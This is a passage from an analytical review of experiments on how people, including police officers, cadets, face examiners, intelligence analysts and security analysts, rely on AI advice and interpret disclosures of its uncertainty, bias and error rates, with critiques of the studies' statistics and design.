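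Telling people the true outcome after every case made their predictions worse. Many started guessing close to 0% or 100%, apparently because each defendant either had or had not broken the terms of release. If a defendant with a 30% risk misses court, that does not show the 30% estimate was wrong, but someone who sees only the outcome could easily think so. Participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the software's under any of the conditions.

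Better predictions may not lead to better decisions. Green and Chen (2020) warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that a risk score could make officials focus more on reducing risk and less on other aims. A judge who focuses on a defendant's 30% risk might give less weight to the job and home the defendant would lose in jail. An experiment that measures only the accuracy of risk estimates would not detect this shift.

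### Making people think first

Hiding an AI's advice until people have thought about the case can reduce automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, clicking a button or waiting 30 seconds.

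In cases where the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. The designs that encouraged reflection raised the 8% to 27%, but people using them were still much less accurate than people who saw no advice.

One of the immediate displays also stated the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, but people who saw this display did not do significantly better than people who saw only the suggestion and explanation. They might have needed more than a percentage to work out which ingredient the AI had missed.

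Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the reflective designs and 56% with the immediate ones. Those averages imply that the reflective designs lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Such a delay is worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than ignoring a right one, as is often true of an arrest.

When participants trusted the AI more, they also tended to do worse on the cases it got wrong. A police force that chooses software by asking officers which screen they like could therefore pick one that makes the AI's errors harder to catch.

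### A parole experiment with bias charts

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether information about an AI's bias makes people's own decisions fairer. They asked 48 Americans, with equal numbers of black and white men and women, to grant or deny parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The order varied between participants.

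The researchers took criminal histories from the COMPAS data and copied them across race and sex, so that each group had the same histories and the same rate of reoffending. They added photographs to make the cases more realistic. They simulated the AI's advice, which was right half the time for every group. The chart showed a supposed difference between ethnic groups in the AI's precision, and how much each factor contributed to it. The researchers generated these values randomly, but made half the charts show high bias and half low bias.

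Neither the advice nor the charts contained any information about the right decision. The experiment could therefore show whether a chart made people more careful, but not whether they could use accurate information about bias to find mistakes.

Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made decisions fairer and improved the precision of denials, meaning the share of people denied parole who went on to reoffend. The table gives their main results, with the last row calculated from the number of decisions.

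| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average precision of denials | 45% | 53% | 63% |
| Gap in accuracy between black and white candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap in accuracy between men and women | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected by chance, with no bias | 28 points | 20 points | 14 points |

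The racial gap is the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy for black and white candidates, averaged over all participants. Someone with no bias can easily have a large gap after only eight decisions. Getting three of four black candidates right and two of four white ones produces a gap of 25 points. Over more decisions, luck evens out. If each decision has a chance p of being right, and a participant makes n decisions about each racial group, the average gap from chance alone is roughly:

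expected gap = √(2/π) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The second square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two accuracy rates. Multiplying it by √(2/π), about 0.8, gives the average size of the difference, regardless of which group was more accurate. The formula gives average gaps of about 28, 20 and 14 points when p is 0.6 and n is 4, 8 and 16 respectively. It is slightly too high when n is very small; an exact calculation for four decisions per group gives 27 points.

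The reported gaps are therefore no larger than those expected from unbiased participants. Chance alone would halve the gap as the number of decisions rose from 8 to 32. The reported racial gap fell by slightly more than half, but the extra fall is about the size of the sampling error with 48 people. The gap between men and women shrank almost identically, although the charts concerned only ethnicity and nobody had told participants that the AI might be biased by sex. The number of decisions is enough to explain both results, even if the charts had no effect.

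Daish and colleagues anticipated this problem and report that, in a simulation with synthetic data, the variability from the different numbers of decisions was non-significant. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, which predicts a large fall from chance alone. They used absolute gaps because one participant's bias against black candidates could otherwise cancel another's bias against white ones. A fairer test would keep the absolute gaps but compare the same number of decisions in each condition.

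The formula treats all decisions as equally difficult, but chance gaps are somewhat smaller when some cases are easy and others hard. The reported figures could therefore include some real bias, but they are not evidence that the charts reduced it.

The rise in precision is also doubtful. Half the candidates were reoffenders, so if 60% of all decisions were right, at least 55% of all denials must have been right. The 45% must therefore be an average over participants, which can differ from the share of all denials that were correct. For example, if the calculation counted precision as zero whenever there were no denials to assess, it would lower the average most in the condition with the fewest decisions. Even if the rise was real, people could have achieved it only by granting parole to more reoffenders, because accuracy did not change and half the candidates were reoffenders.

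The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, but they lowered the system's average usability rating from 73 to 65 out of 100. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, even after watching a video on how to read the charts.

### From volunteers to officers

Experiments with volunteers can reveal problems that probably do not depend on police training. If people with a few minutes to study a screen take a red light to mean that an answer is wrong, a busy officer could do the same. It is also relatively cheap to compare several displays with volunteers before asking a police force to try one.

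The size of an effect is less likely to carry over. An officer may have local knowledge or other evidence, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that people who are more skilled at a task gain more from combining their judgement with an AI's. In their newer analysis, online workers also tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. But officers may face pressure from supervisors or a queue of cases, which could leave them less time to question a suggestion.

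The AI also made frequent errors in the laboratory. It was wrong about one meal in four and one email in five, so participants often had reason to doubt it. Only about one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition alerts was mistaken. An officer could see a hundred correct alerts before a false one, and an experiment with frequent errors is weak evidence of how alert that officer would still be.

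Most of these experiments also treated every mistake as equally bad. Zhang and colleagues' participants earned 5 cents for a correct answer and lost 2 cents for any wrong one. An experiment scored this way can't show whether decisions became more proportionate. Participants also had to choose an answer or estimate a risk from what was on the screen, and none could take a smaller step, such as asking for a better photograph or ringing an employer.

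## Experiments with cadets, police officers and intelligence analysts

Professionals might use a score or a warning better than online volunteers do, because they have relevant training and expect to make such decisions at work. The few experiments that included professionals measured how people interpreted a display, how much they relied on advice, or how accurate their answers were. None let participants choose between a milder and a more severe action, so they didn't test proportionality directly.

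### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds per picture. In most of these rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

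The disclosure was a single line stating either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that its testing and training were still under way. The experiment therefore tested both the advice and a statement about the adviser's limits, although that statement gave no error rate.

The main outcome was reliance, measured by whether people changed their answers. They did so in 23% of rounds with advice. In rounds with an AI adviser, the "extensive testing" line raised that rate by less than 2 percentage points. The line had less effect on people with below-average trust in AI.

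Participants' skill also affected how much they relied on the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. The perfect scorers paid more attention to the disclosure, changing their answers about 20% of the time when the AI was extensively tested and 16% when it was not.

Knowledge of AI had a less regular effect. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people too confident in AI, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got only 53% of practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to consider a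 second opinion. A separate analysis of accuracy supports the conclusion better. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a wrong answer, rather than replacing a right one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they measured both reliance and accuracy. They measured accuracy only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful participant could check the answer against the picture.

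| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser's testing was unfinished | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer when AI advice was right, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
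| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The first two rows cover human and AI advisers together. The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of changing answers, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, with no explanation of why these are higher. Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians in both sets of figures.

Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while being told this made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's quality. But the experiment made the advice right or wrong at random, whatever participants were told about testing, so paying attention to that information could not have made anyone more accurate. The result shows that a vague assurance can make cadets rely more on a system, but whether this improves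 their decisions depends on whether the assurance is true.

The accuracy percentages, 3.9% and 9.0%, appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Each participant had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each. For 236 cadets, that comes to about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 reported in the paper. For rounds with wrong advice only, a statistical model in the paper predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

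Kahn and colleagues classify the rounds in the fourth row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often. But if the advice was correct in about half of all rounds, a figure of 45% means that participants kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Many of those first answers were presumably already correct, so keeping them did not mean rejecting the advice.

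The groups could have differed in how readily they accepted corrections, despite the equal percentages. If first answers were as accurate as those given during practice, cadets would have started with a wrong answer in 23 of 100 rounds with right advice, and civilians in 48. Each group changed its answer in about 10 or 11, so cadets would have accepted nearly half of the corrections they needed and civilians only about a fifth. These figures are only illustrative, because accuracy may have been different under time pressure. As acknowledged in the paper, its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

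It is also unclear why cadets followed wrong advice less often. They did much better in the practice rounds, so they may have needed an adviser less. The statistical model behind the 8.3% and 18.2% adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, which makes skill a less likely explanation, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when chatbots were much more familiar. The civilians came from nine countries, and the cadets were volunteers from one American academy. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but nobody assigned that teaching at random, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it made the difference.

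The experiment also could not test what happens when a system fails to raise an alert, because participants gave only one answer in rounds without advice. An officer watching a radar screen may need to notice an enemy aircraft that the software has missed, and these results do not show whether cadets would do that better than civilians. Participants also did not have to decide whether to fire.

### Dutch police officers

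Police officers can often compare the software's advice with their own relevant experience. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) studied how that experience affects their trust in it. They gave 124 Dutch street-level officers up to three written scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI predicted the suspects' escape routes and recommended one of two places for the officer to go.

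Only one of the two places matched what officers had said in earlier interviews about how such suspects flee. In the robbery, for example, that place was near a motorway. The AI recommended one of the two at random, sometimes with a short explanation, such as that robbers often escape by motorway.

On a scale from 1 to 7, officers' trust averaged about 5.3 for advice that fitted police experience and about 4.9 for advice that contradicted it. Trust in the contradictory advice averaged 4.7 without explanations and 5.0 with them, but the overall effect of explanations was not statistically significant. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

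The explanations gave reasons for the advice but did not include how often it was wrong, so the study did not test disclosure of the system's limits. The study measured trust and reliance but could not measure accuracy, because the scenarios did not establish where the suspect really went. The analysis also excluded a group that had received no advice, so the results do not show how many officers would have chosen the motorway without advice.

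Selten and colleagues argue that officers can correct some faulty advice because they weigh it against what they know. This habit is a weakness when the software and the officers are wrong in the same way. If police have patrolled one district heavily for years, it may appear to have the most crime both in the records and in officers' memories. Officers would then have little reason to question software that sends them back there, and might distrust a corrected system that sends them elsewhere.

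Participants in a later Dutch experiment did receive information about uncertainty. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired police officers and 180 members of the public to choose where to send patrols. Serving officers were reluctant to take part because of the debate about the EU's AI Act. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose a place, saw an AI's choice and then made a final decision.

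Some participants saw only the AI's choice. The others also saw an explanation as text, pictures or both. The text version gave a confidence score, attributed the remaining percentage to possible unknowns, listed how much each factor had contributed, and described a similar past case.

The outcomes were trust, reliance and whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Among members of the public, no format had a significant effect on any measure of appropriate trust, although people found some of the explanations useful. The retired officers' results showed no clear difference between formats either. Officers who saw text and pictures together rated their trust in the AI at an average of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers, but with only about three officers per format, this difference could easily be due to chance.

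The design gave people little chance to benefit from information about the AI's reliability. The researchers classed the AI as trustworthy in four of the eight rounds, based on how much location data it supposedly had. It was right in two of those four rounds and in two of the other four. If the confidence scores followed the same classification, even a participant who understood them perfectly could not have used them to spot wrong advice. The investigation notes were more useful, pointing to the right place in all four rounds in which the researchers classed the participant as knowledgeable, but in only one of the other four.

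Participants' comments suggest two ways an explanation can fail. Half of the retired officers said they followed their own reasoning first and then looked at the AI's recommendation. Twelve members of the public said they accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow. A detailed disclosure could therefore increase reliance on the system if the reader gives up halfway through.

The experiment with Colombian police captains is stronger evidence about disclosure because it gave officers the figures they needed to work out the right answer. Many still failed to correct for unreported crime. A screen that divided reported crimes by the reporting rate, and showed the resulting estimate next to the reported number, might have helped more than the reporting rates alone.

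### Face examiners and candidate lists

Police rely on a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes in a face search, but comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even for people who do it at work. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In a separate test, the officers were no more accurate than students. Some officers did very well, but their performance was unrelated to their training or length of experience.

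A later experiment used candidate lists like those from a police search. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people a passport photograph and eight similar faces that commercial software had found in a database of over a million. Half the lists contained an older picture of the same person. Participants had to pick out that person or say nobody matched. The experiment measured accuracy and did not test any disclosure.

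Students were right only 45% of the time for adults and 39% for children. The researchers then compared 48 untrained people, 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job, and seven specialist facial examiners. The passport officers did no better than the untrained group, despite having an average of eight years in the job. The examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

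The examiners had more training and spent more of their day on detailed comparisons, but their employer may also have selected people with a talent for the work. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and seven people are a small sample. But it suggests that an investigator learns little from the phrase "checked by a trained operator" without the operator's error rate. White and colleagues estimate that human mistakes could halve the accuracy that face recognition software achieves in benchmark tests. If so, a report that gives only the software's error rate omits a large source of error.

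The task differed from police work in two important ways. It used passport photographs, which are usually much clearer than CCTV pictures, and this probably made the task easier. The correct person was also in half of the lists, whereas matches are rare in many real searches, and someone who expects to find nothing may miss the occasional real match.

Research on fingerprint examiners shows why it might help to hide the software's ranking. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled database search results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one.

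The 2025 paper tested a similar effect with faces, using 149 members of the public. Participants compared a picture of a robber with three similar-looking people, all presumably innocent. Each face was randomly assigned a "confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated similarity to the robber at an average of 4.2 for the face scored 98, 3.6 for the one scored 90 and 3.2 for the one scored 84. About three quarters of participants picked one of the three as the robber. The experiment measured perceived similarity and accuracy, and it tested the effect of showing a score, not of showing the score's limits. Participants may not have paid close attention, since only 21 made fewer than two mistakes when asked what they had seen.

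Showing people a score instead of just a decision may not help them find errors either. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which Londoners were given the real output of a highly accurate system. Only one pair of pictures in ten showed two different people. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the system's similarity score or just its decision.

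### How readers interpret probability words

Intelligence analysts usually express uncertainty with terms from a fixed scale, but readers may not know what the terms mean on that scale. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) reports an experiment with 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw charts in which lines connected 12 people to an insurgent group. Each line showed how likely the person was to be a member, using an English probability term in one chart, darkness in another and thickness in a third. Participants estimated each probability as a percentage. The experiment measured the accuracy of these interpretations, not of any decision.

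For every 10-point rise in the intended probability, participants' estimates rose by an average of 8 percentage points with words, 7.7 with darkness and 7.2 with thickness. Words were significantly better than thickness, but the difference between words and darkness could have been due to chance. Participants were also more consistent with words, giving the same estimate 84% of the time when a term appeared twice in a chart, compared with 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness.

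The charts had no key, and about a fifth of participants took darker lines to mean a lower probability. The researchers ignored this reversal when scoring the visual charts, so someone who read every line backwards could still score well. On a real screen, that person would mistake the strongest suspects for the weakest. A key would be an obvious improvement and might also help people read the visual formats more accurately.

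People misinterpreted two of the British terms. "Remote chance" should mean no more than 5%, but the median estimate was 30%, higher than the median of 10% for "highly unlikely". "Realistic possibility" should mean at least 40% but less than 50%, and the median estimate was 60%. Median estimates for the other British terms fell within their intended ranges, but individual estimates varied widely. For a typical term, the highest and lowest estimates were 64 percentage points apart.

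Such misreadings could change a decision. In the earlier face search example, a home visit required a probability of at least 50%. An officer who takes "realistic possibility" to mean 60% would make the visit, although the analyst meant less than 50%.

The participants were not native English speakers and had no table of the intended meanings, so readers who have such a table might do better. But Dhami and colleagues cite earlier research in which British and Canadian analysts also overestimated "remote chance". They recommend that British intelligence stop using "realistic possibility", a term that the head of one Canadian military intelligence unit had already banned.

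An early study cited by Dhami and colleagues suggested that recipients of intelligence assessments attached lower probabilities to the terms than the analysts did. A commander could therefore read a warning as weaker than the analyst intended.

Probabilities expressed in words are also hard to combine. Suppose that a source is "likely" to be reliable and that, if so, a target is "likely" to be in a building. If each "likely" means 65%, the chance that both are true is only 42%, but a reader might call the combined result "likely" too. Research found that analysts used guesswork to combine verbal probabilities, which made their judgements less accurate.

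Putting numbers in brackets after the terms, or showing them when the reader points at a word, has produced moderate improvements in other fields, though some readers ignore the numbers. Researchers can also measure how people interpret many phrases and build a scale from those whose meanings overlap least. Dhami and colleagues report that this has worked in an intelligence setting. Their own experiment did not include numbers, so it did not test whether "65%" would have been clearer than "likely".

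## Studies of security alerts in cyber defence

Security analysts get more feedback on their judgements than intelligence analysts, who may never learn whether anyone had planned an attack they called "likely". Security analysts may judge dozens of alerts in a shift, software logs every decision, and later events often show which ones were wrong. For instance, a locked-out employee complains at once, or an investigation traces a theft back to an alert that someone had closed. Researchers can therefore study many real decisions, but the logs are more complete for wrongly blocked users than for missed attacks, which are counted only if somebody discovers them.

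Analysts can also judge an alarm correctly for the wrong reason. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases built from real alarms on their own network, with no AI advice. The analysts correctly judged whether a case was a real security problem 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the cases well. A log that records only decisions would not show how often analysts fail to identify the cause.

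### Why most alerts are false

Suppose software examines a million events in a day, of which 20 are malicious. It detects 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. It raises 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are real. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about a similar network, where two intrusions a day each left ten records. If r is the base rate, d the share of malicious events detected and f the false positive rate, then:

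precision = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Because malicious events are so rare, detecting all 20 of them would raise the precision only from 1.8% to 2%, whereas cutting false alerts to one in 100,000 harmless events would raise it to 64%. Axelsson expected operators to stop trusting a system even if half its alarms were real. The evidence came from places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet run the experiment with security staff.

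Analysts now process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a negligible fraction are confirmed as break-ins, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

Grouping alerts by machine can help. Suppose the 1,000 false alerts fall at random on 500 machines, while each of the two intrusions sets off about nine alerts on a single machine. Across all 500 machines, a harmless one would reach nine alerts only about once every eight days, so most machines with that many would have an intruder. In practice, false alerts also cluster. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, quote a manager whose language model kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

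### Alert fatigue and harmless causes

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and trust that comes from receiving too many alerts, most of them false. It may have contributed to the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic recount in *99% False Positives* (2022) that a new detection tool flagged the malware and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. Target's security staff had also switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files.

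People miss more attacks when attacks are rare, even if no false alerts distract them. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants handled 300 emails in simulated office work, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The experiment measured missed attacks and did not test any disclosure of uncertainty, bias or missing data.

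A filter that removes most attacks could therefore make staff worse at spotting the rest, but it would usually still be worth having. If it cut attacks from 20 to 1 per 100 emails and the share that staff missed doubled from 10% to 20%, successful attacks would still fall from 2 to 0.2 per 100 emails.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about what they mean by a false positive. One analyst estimated that 99% of alarms were false positives. But interviewees attributed many of these to "benign triggers", where the software correctly detects what it was designed to detect but the cause is innocent. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

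An analyst who sees only "99% false positives" might conclude the detector is broken. A note that a customer's furniture orders trigger the rule several times a day would be more useful, because the analyst could check whether the latest alarm came from an order.

### Trials of AI assistants

Microsoft, a vendor, ran the largest recent trial, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). It tested an assistant for sorting emails that employees had reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. One group worked alone. Another saw the assistant's verdict and reasons, and a notice that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A third group saw the emails in the assistant's order but did not know about it. The trial tested the advice and the notice together, so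 it can't show the effect of the notice alone.

The assistant made no mistakes on the original emails, so Microsoft changed some verdicts. Each set of 25 emails then included one attack marked safe and one harmless email flagged as an attack, which made the notice accurate.

| | Analysts alone | Analysts with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks that the assistant had flagged | 18% | 12% |
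| Missed attacks that the assistant had cleared | 17% | 46% |
| Flagged harmless emails that the assistant had cleared | 35% | 14% |
| Flagged harmless emails that the assistant had also flagged | 48% | 54% |

The differences in the first and last rows could be due to chance. Analysts with the assistant did not automatically agree when it labelled an email an attack, but they often agreed when it labelled one harmless. Given how many emails of each kind they saw, both groups missed about 0.9 attacks per 25 emails, but analysts with the assistant flagged about three harmless emails, compared with about seven for those without it.

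Relying on the assistant's "not malicious" verdicts made sense under the trial's scoring, even though accepting a wrong one looks like automation bias. Analysts earned four points for identifying an attack and one for clearing a harmless email, so flagging an email raised their expected score only if it had more than a 20% chance of being an attack. Of the 20 emails that the assistant cleared, an analyst working alone would on average flag 0.83 attacks and 6.65 harmless emails. Only about 11% of those flags would be correct, so overriding the assistant would have lost points.

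If missing an attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert falls to a 1/11, or about 9%, probability of attack. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose showing analysts a recommendation based on this threshold alongside a calibrated probability, but they tested the idea only on simulated analysts. Their display also labels probabilities between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain and escalates those alerts as a precaution. This never changes a decision, because the rule already escalates everything above 9%.

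Bono recommends hiding the emails that the assistant clears. Most of the trial's headline gain comes from hiding them. Analysts would then find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute if the assistant made no mistakes, or about three times as many with a less accurate assistant and a higher share of attacks. When analysts judged every email, the assistant made no significant difference to their total time. But if cleared emails are hidden, nobody can catch an attack the assistant has wrongly cleared. Analysts using the less accurate assistant this way would catch 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for analysts alone. After adjusting for experience, the gap was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss.

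*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Rajhans, who works for another security vendor, Palo Alto Networks, gave 12 analysts and 12 graduate students 16 simulated alerts each.

| Display | Accuracy | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
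| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence, with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The confidence display disclosed uncertainty, but everyone also saw a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether any display was better than no AI. The results also don't separate missed attacks from false alarms. Some novices accepted the written reasons uncritically.

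Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested an assistant that suggests which information to look at and shows evidence for and against each type of attack, but doesn't recommend a decision (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025, *ContextBuddy*). It improved the accuracy of 13 non-experts by 21.1% and cut the time they took by 24%. The study tested explanations, not a statement of the assistant's error rate, and professional analysts may need less help choosing what to look at.

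*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in the security centre of the firm eSentire chose to ask GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. The most common task, at 31%, was understanding or writing computer commands. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) reports that only 4% of requests sought a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, and concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context. However, GPT-4 had no access to the firm's systems, and analysts could not give it confidential data, so it often lacked the information to judge an alert. The study did not measure speed, missed attacks or wrongly blocked users.

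An AI assistant's summary can also hide problems. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by a language model alone often omitted critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model's help took less effort and were easier to read.

### When a dashboard goes quiet

An empty alert screen may mean nothing is wrong or that a sensor is off. Machines send the security team a stream of records, called telemetry, which can stop when someone changes a setting, replaces a server or lets a licence lapse. One manager told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team asks customers about any server that "has gone quiet". Other gaps last longer, because some customers withhold logs or network diagrams from the security firms they hire.

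Intruders may also switch off logging to hide their activity, so missing logs can be evidence of an attack. Suppose 10 of 10,000 servers each have an intruder, and two of those intruders disable logging. Ordinary faults stop logging on another 20 servers, which have no intruders. Two of the 22 servers without logs have an intruder, about 9%, compared with 0.1% of all servers. A screen that shows "0 alerts" for a server that has stopped logging therefore makes one of the riskier machines look safe.

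A better display would show when each server last sent records and which kinds are missing, because a server may keep sending login records after it stops sending records of which programs run. It could also compare the server's own records with traffic recorded elsewhere on the network, which an intruder on that server would find harder to fake. Rajhans suggests marking gaps in a model's training data with a message such as "Training data did not include this device type." None of the trials described above tested whether such messages reduce missed attacks. Some of Moosmann and colleagues' participants complained of missing information even though they had the tools to find it, so a label for missing information should also show where to look.

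### Matching the response to the evidence

Security teams can often start with a mild response and escalate as the evidence grows. The table lists invented ratios for four steps, each compared with the step above it.

| Response | Harm if wrong, relative to benefit if right | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Watch: record more of what the account does | 1/999 | 0.1% |
| Challenge: ask the user to confirm their identity | 1/99 | 1% |
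| Isolate: cut the user's laptop off from the network | 1/9 | 10% |
| Disconnect: take a shared server offline | Equal | 50% |

In the earlier example, where the alternative was to do nothing, a 2% chance of an intruder was enough to justify isolating a laptop. The threshold is higher here because a challenge would stop many intruders with little downside.

Challenging a user to confirm a login also provides evidence of whether an intruder is using the account. Suppose the 18 true and 1,000 false alerts each concern a different account, and the system asks every user to confirm the login on their phone. If 90% of intruders and 5% of genuine users fail, the failures include about 16 intruders and 50 genuine users. The chance that an account has an intruder rises from under 2% to about 24% if the user fails, which justifies isolation. It falls to about 0.2% if the user passes, which still justifies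 watching the account. Isolating every laptop at the first alert would have cut off 1,000 genuine users instead of 50.

The extra step takes time, and it may alert the intruder. Practitioners disagree about how much delay to accept. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that automated responses were too risky, while another thought a delay was worse, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that optimise how long to wait before acting on a signal.

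### Blaming a state for an attack

Attributing an attack to a state combines several claims. Investigators might be 95% sure that a known group carried out the attack, 90% sure that this group works for a particular intelligence agency if so, and 80% sure that the agency ordered the attack if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 68%. On the British scale, the first claim is "almost certain" but the full accusation is only "likely". Investigators should therefore specify which claim a stated probability covers.

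Attackers can also plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics imitated North Korean code, but American and British authorities blamed Russian military intelligence. Clues that are easy to copy deserve little weight, and two security firms do not corroborate each other if they rely on the same clue.

Governments can accuse and respond more firmly as the evidence improves. In January 2021, four American agencies described the hackers who had entered government networks through SolarWinds software as "likely Russian in origin". In April the White House attributed the intrusion to Russia's foreign intelligence service with high confidence and announced sanctions. Part of the evidence for that rating was secret, so outsiders could not check it.

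Analysts who attribute attacks get much less feedback than those who handle alerts, because accused states usually deny responsibility. AI may add its own estimates to this work, but Dreslin and Baweja (2025) note in *Yes, No, Maybe So* that it is still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information these models generate.

### Lessons for policing and war

Axelsson's argument also explains why most candidates in the face search of 10 million records described earlier were false. By contrast, almost all alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras are correct, so officers are more likely to trust a wrong alert than to ignore a right one out of fatigue.

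The Microsoft trial suggests that an output reporting no threat may need as clear a warning as one reporting a threat. A staff officer might similarly question a proposed target but accept a report that no civilians are nearby. Extending the result this way is plausible, but the trial involved only emails, and officers work under different pressures.

Graded responses are sometimes possible in war too, for example when a commander can order more surveillance before a strike. A strike is much harder to reverse than isolating a laptop, so the case for gathering evidence first is stronger.

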